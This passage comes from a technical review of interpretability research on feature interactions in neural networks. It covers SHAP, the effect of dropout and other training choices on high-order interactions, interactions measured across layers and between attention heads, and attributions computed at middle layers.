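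More surprisingly, SHAP is not informative even for additive functions if each feature's part can be an arbitrarily deep tree. In such a function, each SHAP value equals that feature's part minus its average, so SHAP explains the output exactly, but a reader can infer almost nothing from it about the function's other outputs. An uninformative explanation can therefore still be faithful. The theorems limit what a reader can conclude about other inputs, not how accurately SHAP can explain a single output.

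The set of all differentiable functions is also much larger than the set that training is likely to produce. The researchers say the solution is to supplement the scores by showing either that the function is simple or robust, or that the explanation holds throughout a region. They doubt that the usual explanations would meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act without this addition. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

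Random-mask R², measured on new masks, provides part of what they ask for. It shows how well one set of scores describes a network over many masked versions of an input, although their theorems do not cover this case. Gradient saliency usually comes with no such figure. The closest equivalent would be how quickly the gradient changes around the input, which depends on the function the network learned in training.

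## How dropout and other training choices change a network's interactions

Low-order explanations work only if large groups of features contribute little to the output, which depends partly on how developers train the network. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting (learning patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere), makes interactions among large groups harder to learn. The length of training and the choice of loss also affect how much these groups contribute.

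### Why large groups rarely survive dropout

At each training step, dropout randomly sets values to zero, each with probability p, called the dropout rate. Input dropout does this to the features, and activation dropout does it to hidden units, the numbers one layer passes to the next. After training, the network normally uses all of its values.

Lengerich and colleagues begin by calculating that dropout at rate p keeps every feature in a group of k with probability (1−p)^k. At a rate of 0.5, a pair is intact in a quarter of the training steps and a group of four in one sixteenth, so the network has far fewer chances to learn what large groups do together.

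But there are many more large groups to learn from. N features form "N choose k" groups of size k. The table shows both numbers for 25 features at a dropout rate of 0.5, and their product, which is the average number of intact groups in a training input.

| Order k | Possible groups | Chance that a group survives | Intact groups on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 25% | 75 |
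| 4 | 12,650 | 6.25% | 791 |
| 8 | 1,081,575 | 0.39% | 4,225 |
| 12 | 5,200,300 | 0.024% | 1,270 |

The two rates cancel only loosely, though Lengerich and colleagues describe them as effectively cancelling. The number of intact groups still rises with group size up to size 8, and the dropout rate would have to exceed 0.92 before intact pairs became rarer than intact single features. Even so, dropout cuts the average number of intact groups of all sizes from 33.5 million to about 25,000, and the proportion lost is highest for the largest groups.

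### The theorem for a fixed function

Their Theorem 1 makes the argument exact for a function F that we can write as a sum of functional ANOVA parts f_u, one for each group u (section 2). Averaged over random masks M, the output on the masked input X ⊙ M is

Σ [ (1−p)^|u| · f_u(X_u) + a_u(X_u) ], summed over all groups u,

where |u| is the number of features in u. The first term is the group's effect multiplied by its chance of surviving. The extra term covers the masks that remove some or all of the group:

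a_u(X_u) = Σ p^|v| · (1−p)^(|u|−|v|) · f_u(X_u with the features in v set to zero), summed over every non-empty group v inside u.

(The paper prints the two exponents the other way round, which gives the right probabilities only at p = 0.5.)

The extra term vanishes for products whose factors are zero when their features are zero, such as x1·x2·x3. A product of order k then shrinks to exactly (1−p)^k of its original size. For order 4 at a dropout rate of 0.5, the paper's text gives 12.5%, which is the figure for order 3, but the formula gives 6.25%.

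In other cases, dropout can turn part of an interaction into main effects. Take (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1), where the features are independent and each averages 1, so that the function is a pure interaction. At a rate of 0.5, its average over masks is

¼(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) − ¼(x1 − 1) − ¼(x2 − 1) + ¼.

The interaction has shrunk to a quarter, as the theorem predicts, but the function now has two main effects that the original lacks. They arise because dropout replaces features with zero, and their average here is not zero.

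The theorem applies directly when researchers leave dropout on after training, as some do to estimate a network's uncertainty from how much its output varies between masks. Lengerich and colleagues trained networks to predict the product of k independent yes-or-no variables, with enough data for every network to become confident. With dropout on, the output of the k = 1 network hardly changed, but the output of the k = 4 network varied. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a single feature survives 90% of the time, but four features all survive only 66% of the time. The apparent uncertainty therefore partly reflects the order of the rule, even when the network has learned the rule well.

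### From a fixed function to a trained network

Theorem 1 does not describe training, because it masks the function that produces the labels, so the labels change along with the inputs. In training, a photograph of a dog is still labeled "dog" when half of its pixels are missing.

A corollary closes part of this gap by applying the theorem to the gradient that updates the weights, which is a function of the input when the original label is held fixed. Dropout at rate p multiplies the part of the gradient that depends jointly on k features by (1−p)^k, which Lengerich and colleagues call an effective learning rate for interactions of order k. They measured the gradients of untrained networks on targets of order 1 to 4. High dropout rates shrank the gradients slightly for order 1 and severely for order 4.

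That result covers a single update, and a network that learns slowly may still reach the same end point. A small calculation shows when it does. Suppose that the correct output is the product of k independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the network computes c times this product and has to learn c. The right value is 1. Write q for (1−p)^k, the chance that the product survives. The mean squared error in training is

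q·(1 − c)² + (1 − q).

This is lowest at c = 1 for every dropout rate, so dropout does not permanently weaken the interaction. But the slope that moves c towards 1 is only q times as steep as without dropout, so the network learns the interaction more slowly.

Most implementations also divide the surviving values by 1−p, to keep the average input to the next layer unchanged. An intact product is then 1/q times too large, and the error becomes

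(1 − c)² + (1/q − 1)·c².

The second term is a penalty on the strength of the interaction. At a dropout rate of 0.5, its weight is 1 for a main effect, 3 for a pair, 7 for a group of three and 15 for a group of four. The error is lowest at c = q, so the trained network learns a main effect at half its true size and a four-way interaction at a sixteenth. More data does not change this, consistent with Lengerich and colleagues' view that extra data cannot remove the bias from input dropout. Real networks can avoid some of the penalty if several features carry the same information, because one of them will usually survive dropout.

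Dropout also shrinks main effects. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) analyzed dropout in generalized linear models, which combine features by adding them up. They showed that it is approximately a penalty on squared weights, applied after scaling the features by an estimate of the inverse Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about each weight. Dropout therefore penalizes main effects as well as interactions, and the penalty grows with the order of the interaction.

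Better accuracy with dropout is also weak evidence that dropout has suppressed interactions. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) separates dropout's effects by masking only the forward or only the backward pass. Masking only the backward pass, which randomly drops parts of the gradients, performed almost as well as ordinary dropout. Adding independent masks to the forward pass did not help and sometimes hurt. Most of the benefit in those experiments came without computing outputs from masked values, so researchers have to measure interactions directly.

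### Features or hidden units

Lengerich and colleagues derive the same factor, (1−p)^k, for activation dropout, but here k counts hidden units in one layer. Suppose that a hidden unit in the first layer outputs x1·x2·x3·x4. Input dropout at a rate of 0.5 leaves this product intact in an average of one training step out of 16. Activation dropout at the same rate keeps the unit in half of the steps, because the four features are already combined in its output. Activation dropout therefore has little effect on an interaction that an earlier layer has already computed.

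Lengerich and colleagues measured the interactions in trained networks with boosted trees. They first fitted trees that could each use only one feature to the network's outputs, then fitted successively deeper trees to what remained after each step. They checked the method on networks trained to compute a product of known order. It overestimated the higher-order interactions with 100 samples, but became more accurate with 1,000 samples and more accurate still with 10,000.

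They then trained networks on 1,500 examples of 25 random features with pure-noise labels, so every effect a network learned was spurious. With 32 units in each of three hidden layers, both input dropout and activation dropout reduced the learned effects, especially the high-order ones. With 128 units per layer, input dropout worked as well as before, but activation dropout did little. A wider layer can probably hold several versions of the same interaction, so losing some units matters less.

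The paper also uses the distinction between features and hidden units to explain the common advice to use higher dropout rates in deeper layers. A network may need interactions between pixels or words in its first layers to build useful representations. A low rate there lets it learn them, and a high rate later encourages it to add up evidence from separate sources. The paper similarly explains why convolutional image networks tend to use less dropout. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, so the architecture already limits which groups can interact. Both explanations fit the formula, but the paper does not test them by varying the rate across layers.

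### The best dropout rate on data with real interactions

If dropout discourages interactions, the best dropout rate should be lower when the data contain real interactions. Lengerich and colleagues tested this by altering 20 Newsgroups, a dataset of documents in 20 classes. They added k features with random values between 0 and 1, and a 21st class that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. As k rose from 1 to 2 to 3, the best dropout rate they report fell from 0.375 to 0.25 to 0.125.

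The trend is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is weak. At dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, accuracy was between 38% and 40% for k = 2 and between 39% and 41% for k = 3, where the rates of 0.125 and 0.25 tied at 41%. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Only the rate of 0.625 was clearly worse, at 27% for both values of k.

The planted rule is also only partly a high-order interaction, because it is an AND, which has main effects (section 2). With three features that are each above 0.5 half of the time, the three-way interaction accounts for only a seventh of the rule's variance. The main effects together account for three sevenths, and so do the pairwise interactions.

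On New York bicycle hire records, where demand depends on combinations such as the hour and the day of the week, the best dropout rate was 0, and networks with high rates generalised worse. This fits the theory, but the large size of the dataset could also explain it, because protection against overfitting is less useful when there is plenty of data.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted the training data as closely as it can. Lengerich and colleagues followed networks through training on three artificial targets: sin(x0) + cos(x1), which has only main effects, sin(x0)·cos(x1), which they treat as a pair effect, and sin(x0)·cos(x1)·x2, which they treat as a three-way effect. Networks learned simple effects first, with or without dropout. Those with little dropout later overfitted badly by relying on high-order interactions.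 Dropout slows the learning of these interactions further, so early stopping removes more of them when combined with dropout. By itself, early stopping affects an interaction according to when the network learns it, and does not penalise its order.

Weight decay adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. On the noise data, it reduced high-order interactions modestly, and only when it was strong. Above a strength of 0.2, the networks learned to give the same output for every input. These results are a reason to prefer dropout for suppressing interactions, although the comparison covers only small networks on one artificial dataset.

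### Pairs of units and a loss that replaces dropout

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, reached a similar conclusion by studying pairs of features, whose interactions they measured with the Shapley interaction index. Their proof uses the fact that a pair's interaction in a context is the sum of the Möbius effects of the pair and of the larger groups it forms with features from that context (section 2).

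Suppose the context has s features and dropout keeps r of them. The number of groups that add q context features to the pair falls from "s choose q" to "r choose q". If dropout keeps 5 features out of 10, half of the groups with one added feature remain, 22% of those with two, 8% of those with three and 0.4% of those with five. Averaged over all the contexts that dropout can leave, the remaining share is exactly (1−p)^q. This is Lengerich and colleagues' factor, except that the pair itself is never dropped.

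Losing groups weakens the total only if their effects do not cancel, so Zhang and colleagues assume that most of them have the same sign. The function x1·x2·(1 − x3) breaks this assumption. When x3 is present, the output is 0 and x1 and x2 do not interact. When dropout removes x3, their interaction is 1, so dropout strengthens it. Like Theorem 1, the proof concerns a fixed network, so the experiments have to show what happens in training.

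In those experiments, they trained older image classifiers on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured interactions between the hidden units to which they applied dropout. They also tried a more direct approach, which adds the average strength of the interactions to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Computing this for every pair would take too long. Instead, they draw two random groups of units, A and B, each containing 5% of the layer, and a random context S, and penalise the square of

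f(S ∪ A ∪ B) − f(S ∪ A) − f(S ∪ B) + f(S).

The table gives accuracy and interaction strength (in units of 10⁻⁷) for two networks.

| Training | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet interactions | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11 interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dropout | 66.2% | 21.73 | 61.9% | 9.26 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 67.1% | 15.90 | 61.7% | 9.21 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 67.5% | 8.39 | 60.9% | 8.01 |
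| Dropout, rate 0.9 | 57.0% | 3.93 | 28.5% | 2.69 |
| Interaction loss, λ = 500 | 70.0% | 0.50 | 65.9% | 0.02 |
| Interaction loss, λ = 1000 | 64.3% | 0.23 | 66.3% | 0.01 |

Higher dropout rates reduced interactions in both networks, which is the most direct evidence for the theory from real images. A rate of 0.5 removed 61% of the interaction strength in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11, where it also lowered accuracy. Training with the interaction loss removed almost all of the interaction strength and gave the best accuracy in both networks, but took more than twice as long.

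The loss worked better early in the network than late. Zhang and colleagues placed it before a convolutional layer or before one of the final, fully connected layers:

| Network and data | Early layer | Late layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 61.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.6% |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 45.2% | 37.4% |
| VGG-16, CelebA (faces) | 94.6% | 93.9% |

Dropout showed no such pattern. At a fixed rate of 0.5, AlexNet did best with dropout before its first fully connected layer (69.4%, against 67.5% before a convolutional layer). VGG-11 did equally well with dropout before a convolutional layer or before its last fully connected layer (60.9%), and worse in between. The advantage of suppressing interactions early is hard to reconcile with Lengerich and colleagues' idea that early layers need them most, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle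 the question. The networks here had little training data, so they may have needed protection from overfitting more than rich early representations.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 2018 language model BERT on a tenth of a film-review dataset. Dropout lowered the interactions from 36.89 to 24.06 (in units of 10⁻⁵) and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%. The best setting of the interaction loss lowered them to 0.15 and raised accuracy to 78.0%. Judging the sentiment of these reviews apparently required very little interaction between units at the measured layer.

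To connect interactions with overfitting, the researchers gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted these too. Interactions were 12% to 81% stronger on the mislabelled images than on the rest. A network can only fit such an image by memorising details peculiar to it, and a combination of many details identifies an image better than any single detail does.

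Both accounts of dropout include the factor (1−p)^k, but they measure different things. Lengerich and colleagues decompose a network's outputs over a whole dataset by the number of input features involved. Zhang and colleagues measure interactions between pairs of hidden units on individual images. Most of the interaction strength they found was in small contexts, and dropout reduced it there too. Their results show that dropout weakens interactions in general. The evidence that it weakens interactions among large groups of input features more than those among small groups comes mainly from the artificial data.

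### Strong interactions in small and large contexts

Dropout affects interactions according to group size, but the interaction between a pair of features also depends on its context, meaning how many other features are present (section 2). Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the average strength of pair interactions at each context size. They tested networks that included two kinds of image classifiers, models for 3D point clouds, language models such as BERT, and simple networks for tabular data. In all of them, interactions were strong when less than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the other features were present, and much weaker when about half were. They call this U shape the interaction bottleneck. It had appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end of training.

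Their explanation concerns the number of possible contexts. A pair among n features has "n−2 choose m" contexts of size m. With 12 features, there is one empty context, one full context of ten features, and 252 contexts of five features. In a photograph of a bird, a nearly complete context always looks much the same, but half of the patches might show the tail, the branch or a mixture of unrelated pieces. Each of these half-size contexts changes the weights in a somewhat different direction, and the changes largely cancel.

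The theorem assumes that these pushes average zero over pairs and contexts. The strength with which the network learns interactions at context size m is then proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √(n−2 choose m).

With 12 features, contexts of five get 3% of the strength of the empty context, and the full context gets 9%.

For realistic inputs, the formula predicts far too deep a trough. With 100 image patches, interactions in mid-sized contexts would have less than 10⁻¹⁴ of the strength of those in the empty context. Deng and colleagues therefore use a much smaller effective number of features, arguing that networks learn highly redundant representations. The curve then closely matches their measurements, but because they could choose the effective number, the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears.

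Part of the U shape may also come from the measure, which averages a pair's interaction over all contexts of one size before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in that average, especially at middle sizes, where there are many contexts. A function that returned an unrelated random number for every mask would therefore produce a U shape without any training. A low value at middle sizes may mean that a pair interacts strongly there, but in different directions in different contexts.

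Strong interactions in large contexts do not require large groups (section 2). Suppose that x1 and x2 appear with ten other features, and

f = x1·x2·(1 − 0.2·number of other features present).

The interaction of x1 and x2 is 1 in the empty context, 0 when five other features are present and −1 when all ten are. Its strength falls as the context grows, then rises to a high value in the largest context, although no group of more than three features has a Möbius effect.

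### Shifting the balance between contexts

Deng and colleagues also built losses that strengthen or weaken interactions in a chosen range of context sizes. Take a random set S1 containing a share r1 of the features and a larger set S2 that contains S1 and has a share r2. The losses use the average of

v(S2) − (r2/r1)·v(S1).

If the network were additive and its output for the fully masked input were 0, the two terms would cancel on average, because S2 would contribute r2/r1 times as much to the output as S1. The remaining difference comes from interactions, mainly in contexts near the size of S1 and never in contexts larger than S2. One loss trains the network to classify inputs from this difference alone, which strengthens the interactions in that range. The other loss makes classification from the difference as uncertain as possible, which weakens those interactions.

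With these losses, they produced networks that favoured small, medium or large contexts, and compared them with ordinary ones:

| Network and data | Measure | Small contexts | Ordinary | Large contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Training loss | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Rise in loss on test data | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | Training loss | 0.226 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
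| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | Rise in loss on test data | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 |
| Eight-layer network, census data | Accuracy under attack | 44.65% | 39.33% | 2.02% |

The last row comes from adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Networks that favoured small contexts fitted the training data less closely, but they resisted attacks better and generalised better, with lower test loss. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was close to that of the other networks, so their lower loss probably means they were less overconfident when wrong.

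Networks that favoured large contexts relied more on the overall layout of a picture. They did much better on pictures with only the edges masked than on pictures with random patches masked, while networks that favoured small contexts did about equally well on both.

A related study, *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), examined adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked inputs to make it more robust. It found that attacks on ordinary image classifiers mainly change interactions in large contexts. Adversarial training made these interactions harder to disturb. It also led networks to learn more small-context interactions specific to one category, such as the details of a particular bird's head. Both studies come from Quanshi Zhang's research group and use the same measure, so their agreement is not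 independent confirmation.

### Fine-tuning language models

The research on dropout mostly concerns small networks trained from scratch. Developers of language models usually start with a model already trained on a very large amount of text and fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked how this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes interactions. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 families on datasets of emotion labels, legal questions and general instructions. They used LoRA, a common technique that trains only small added sets of weights.

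For selected words in each prompt, they computed AND and OR interactions at intervals during training. They sorted these into interactions that the model had at the start and lost, interactions that it kept throughout, and new ones. Two numbers measured their quality:

- The uncancelled share is the size of the sum of all effects divided by the sum of their sizes. Effects of 3, 1, −2 and −2 give 0, and effects of 3, 1, 2 and 2 give 1.
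- The shared proportion is the part of the total strength that belongs to interactions found with the same sign in a different model trained on the same data.

Training had two stages. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, most of which involved many words. Almost none of the lost interactions appeared in the other model, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. The interactions that survived mostly involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the other model. In the second stage, the models gained many new interactions among many words, whose effects again largely cancelled, while the gap between training loss and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and does so quickly, before the models begin to overfit. They suggest tracking interactions to decide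 when to stop training.

The first stage lasts 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, which is about one pass through the 58,000 comments in the emotion dataset. The experiment ran for 30 passes, but many developers would stop after a few, so the first stage could be a substantial part of their training.

The way the researchers sort interactions also exaggerates the difference between old and new ones. They count an interaction only if its effect exceeds a threshold, and class it as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every check. If it drops below the threshold and later returns, they count it as new from then on. Strong interactions are therefore likely to be classed as preserved, and weak ones as removed or new. Strong interactions are also more likely to appear in a second model.

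The widening gap in loss does not depend on this classification, so it remains sound evidence of overfitting. The label "noise" is less well supported, because effects that cancel on the full prompt can still matter on masked prompts (section 5). Long fine-tuning may therefore add high-order interactions that a short explanation would wrongly omit, whether or not they help the model predict the next word.

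## How interactions change from layer to layer

Interactions change during training (section 7), and they also change from layer to layer in a trained network. Each layer can combine what earlier layers have computed, so a joint effect of several words or image patches must form in one or more of the layers. If a network has combined its features by some middle layer, the remaining layers may be close to additive. Scores computed at that layer might then be more faithful than scores computed at the input.

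### Reading interactions off a middle layer

The formulas in section 2 need a single number for each masked input, but a middle layer produces thousands. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, get that number from a linear classifier:

1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the usual labels from the values of one layer, using the network's own training data.
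3. Run every masked version of an input through the network up to that layer, and record the classifier's log-odds for the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Compute the interactions of the input features from these log-odds.

The results for different layers are comparable because the same patches or words are masked for every layer, even though the units of one layer have no counterparts in the next.

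Suppose a network computes the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, in two steps. Its first layer passes on the three features, and its second adds a unit u = x2·x3. A linear classifier on the first layer can only compute a weighted sum of x1, x2 and x3, so it has no interaction between x2 and x3. A linear classifier on the second layer can also use u, which introduces the interaction.

Cheng and colleagues use both AND interactions, which are the Möbius effects of section 2, and OR interactions, which take effect if at least one member of the group is present:

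I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N ∖ T), summed over every subset T of S.

A function that outputs 1 when x1 or x2 is present needs three AND effects, 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair. It needs only one OR effect, because the OR formula gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone. The researchers split each output into a part for ANDs and a part for ORs, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. Because small errors can create large spurious interactions, they also let the fit adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the full and fully masked outputs. Limits of 3% and 5% gave almost the same results.

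They applied this to a seven-layer fully connected network (MLP-7) and two image classifiers (VGG-11 and ResNet-20), each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They also tested DistilBERT and BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews. To check every mask, they used only 10 patches of each digit, 12 patches of each photograph and 10-word sentences.

At the output, an average of 21.8 interactions per digit and 45.6 per photograph were salient, meaning at least 5% as strong as the strongest in any of the images. About 2,000 AND and OR interactions were possible for a digit and 8,000 for a photograph, so about 1% or fewer were salient. However, the patches covered only about a tenth of each digit image and a fifth of each photograph.

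### Completeness and redundancy

To compare a layer with the output, Cheng and colleagues find how much of each interaction the two share. If the effects have the same sign, the shared part is the smaller of the two, and otherwise it is 0. The table shows an invented example:

| Pair | Effect at the layer | Effect at the output | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1,2} | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| {1,3} | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
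| {2,3} | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total size | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Completeness is the shared strength divided by the total strength at the output, here 1.5/3 = 50%. Redundancy is the share of the layer's strength that does not last until the output, here 3.5/5 = 70%. The researchers compute both separately for each order.

Classifiers trained on early layers had fewer high-order interactions than those trained on later layers. Completeness began to rise early, and in most networks the early and middle layers already had most of the interactions found at the output. High-order interactions did not become very complete even in late layers. Redundancy usually rose and then fell from early to late layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers learn the useful interactions along with many useless ones, which later layers remove.

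Their description of individual networks is more varied:

| Network and data | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, digits and photographs | Learn useful interactions | Learn useful interactions | Remove high-order interactions |
| MLP-7 and VGG-11, photographs | Have few usable interactions | Gradually learn useful ones, with little redundancy | Change little |
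| DistilBERT and BERT, film reviews | Have few usable interactions | Learn useful ones and many redundant ones | Remove redundant ones, mostly high-order |

On two tabular datasets, MLP-7 also learned the useful interactions quickly and without much redundancy, so the rise and fall is common in these experiments but not universal.

### What a linear classifier can show

The method itself is partly responsible for the shortage of high-order interactions in early layers. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit depends on a few neighbouring pixels. A linear classifier only adds these units up, so it can hardly detect a joint effect of distant patches in that layer, however the network was trained.

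The classifier can also add interactions of its own. With two classes, as in the film reviews, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the layer's values, so any interaction must come from the network. With ten classes, the log-odds are

z_y − log Σ e^(z_k), summed over every class k other than y,

where z_k is the classifier's raw score for class k and y is the correct class. The logarithm combines nine scores in a nonlinear way, which can create interactions even if every raw score is additive.

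A bigger problem is that the classifier shows what can be read from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. Suppose a middle layer has a unit that responds to two blue patches together. A classifier trained on that layer might use this unit to recognise birds because it has no better evidence. The full network might ignore the unit and recognise birds by their beaks, which only later layers detect. The method would then count the interaction between the blue patches as learned and then forgotten, even though the network never relied on it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they aim to measure how far a layer's features are directly usable for classification. A linear classifier suits that aim. To show that later layers remove redundant interactions, researchers would also need to change the middle layer directly and measure the effect on the output.

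*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a network's internal computation can change when its input image is altered. This is a problem if the output no longer depends on the features that produced the original prediction. Interactions read from a middle layer on masked inputs could partly describe the changed computation rather than the original one.

### Low-order interactions are more often shared and more stable

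Cheng and colleagues also compared different networks trained for the same task, using layers a little over halfway through each. For each order, they divided the number of salient interactions found in both networks by the number found in at least one. This overlap was usually higher for low orders, which they take as a sign that low-order interactions generalise better.

Some of the difference would arise by chance. With 12 features, there are 66 possible pairs and also 66 possible groups of ten. If two networks each had 20 salient pairs picked at random, the overlap would be about 18%. If each had only two salient groups of ten, it would be about 2%. Low-order interactions are stronger in these networks, so more of them probably count as salient, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

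To test stability, the researchers added slight random noise to each input, recomputed the interactions and divided the average size of each effect by its standard deviation. This ratio was lower for higher-order interactions. They checked that the noise was about equally large relative to the signal in groups of every size. But the formula for interactions amplifies noise in large groups (section 2), which could explain part of the drop. The amplification may be weaker here, because masked versions of one input share much of the same noise. Whatever the cause, an explanation with many high-order terms is less likely to hold for a slightly different input.

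### The first layers and the inputs with complex interactions

The high-order, largely cancelling interactions linked to overfitting in section 7 appear on only some inputs. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call these inputs "confusing samples" and identify them by computing the average order of each input's interactions, weighted by strength.

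ResNet-56 networks that started from different random weights had almost entirely different confusing samples, although they were similarly accurate. To find out why, the researchers copied the first nine convolutional layers from other trained networks and then varied one thing at a time:

| What differed between the two networks | Their confusing samples |
| --- | --- |
| The first nine layers | Almost entirely different |
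| The training images (two separate sets of 1,000) | More similar |
| The starting weights of the later layers | Similar |
| The design of the later layers (ResNet-56 or ResNet-32) | Similar |

In the last three rows, the two networks had the same first nine layers. Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar, even with different training images. The results in the first three rows also held for Bert-Tiny, a very small language model, when the researchers treated its first block of layers as the low layers.

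The confusing samples partly overlapped with the inputs that had the highest loss during training. Some inputs had a high loss because the network had found few interactions of any kind. Other inputs had many cancelling interactions but also enough simple ones to keep the network confident.

The researchers' method of measuring interactions probably exaggerates the effect of the first layers. They masked patches of the feature map that the first layers produce, rather than the pixels. Two networks with the same first layers therefore received identical features, and each mask had the same effect on both. Networks with different first layers received different features, so their interactions would probably have differed anyway. Masking the pixels would make the comparison fairer. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) also masks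 an early feature map, so some published interactions among "image patches" leave out how the first layers combined those patches.

Even so, the differences between whole networks suggest that a photograph may have an accurate low-order explanation for one network but not for another, equally accurate one. Developers therefore need to measure random-mask R² on the network they use.

### Interactions between attention heads

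Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study interactions between attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between words. Their language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, so each group had 96 heads. They switched off random sets of heads in one group 5,000 times, and each time recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. ProxySPEX then estimated the Fourier coefficients of this accuracy.

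Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the squared coefficients in the deeper groups. Most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Accounting for interactions also helped the researchers choose which heads to remove. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced model was more accurate than models reduced using an additive LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices.

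These are interactions among heads, so they do not show how the words of the prompt interact. Suppose two late heads both copy the word "Lincoln" to the answer position, and either head is enough to produce the answer. The heads then have a strong OR interaction, although the answer depends on a single word. Conversely, one head could combine five words and appear only as a main effect.

When Butler and colleagues switched off some heads in a layer, they scaled up the output of that layer's other heads to compensate. This affects how to read the result because rescaling creates interactions within a layer but never between layers. The effect seems small, however. If the contributions of a layer's heads simply added up, rescaling would put only about 3% of the variance into interactions, at every depth.

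If switching off late heads barely changes accuracy, interactions could be a large share of a small total effect. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in higher layers are typically less important than those in lower layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) removed the contribution of one layer at a time and found that, beyond a certain depth, layers no longer influence the model's predictions of later words.

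Studies that define interactions differently find the peak elsewhere. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head was active while a model wrote a 100-token response. They measured the synergy between pairs of heads, which is the information about a pair's next state that is available only from both heads together. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, synergy was highest in the middle layers, and early and late heads mostly carried overlapping information. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern among its expert modules, which are specialised parts of a layer. In checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an earlier model, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

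Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also found that heads combining information are concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. The peak was less distinct when they measured only each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Neither result contradicts ProxySPEX, because synergy describes how the heads' activity is related over time, while the ProxySPEX experiment measured their effect on accuracy. But the finding that interactions grow with depth applies only to a particular measure of interaction.

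### Attributions computed at a middle layer

In the two-step version of the running example, the part of the network after the second layer computes x1 + 2u. This is additive, so gradient times input, occlusion and the Shapley value all give x1 a score of 1 and u a score of 2, although they disagreed at the input. But the interaction between x2 and x3 now takes place in the first two layers, which these scores do not explain. The score for u therefore does not show that u needs both x2 and x3, or how to divide the 2 between them.

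The best evidence on real networks comes from *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), which extends the work that introduced DiFull (section 4). The study treated the lower layers as fixed preprocessing and applied each method to the rest of the network. On the ordinary 2 × 2 grid of photographs, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input placed more of their positive credit on the correct photograph at deeper layers, in seven image classifiers. At the last convolutional layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM, which researchers usually apply only there. Grad-CAM did badly at almost every earlier layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from explaining a smaller part of the network.

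On the ordinary grid, credit outside the correct photograph may be right (section 4), so this does not show that scores at deeper layers are more faithful. On DiFull, where such credit is certainly wrong, the gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, and occlusion did slightly worse at deeper layers.

The improvement on the ordinary grid may also have little to do with interactions. Maps from deep layers are coarse, which averages out the grain described in section 6. Rao and colleagues blurred the input-level Integrated Gradients maps for the classifier VGG19, and the blurred maps located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, although they still explained the whole network.

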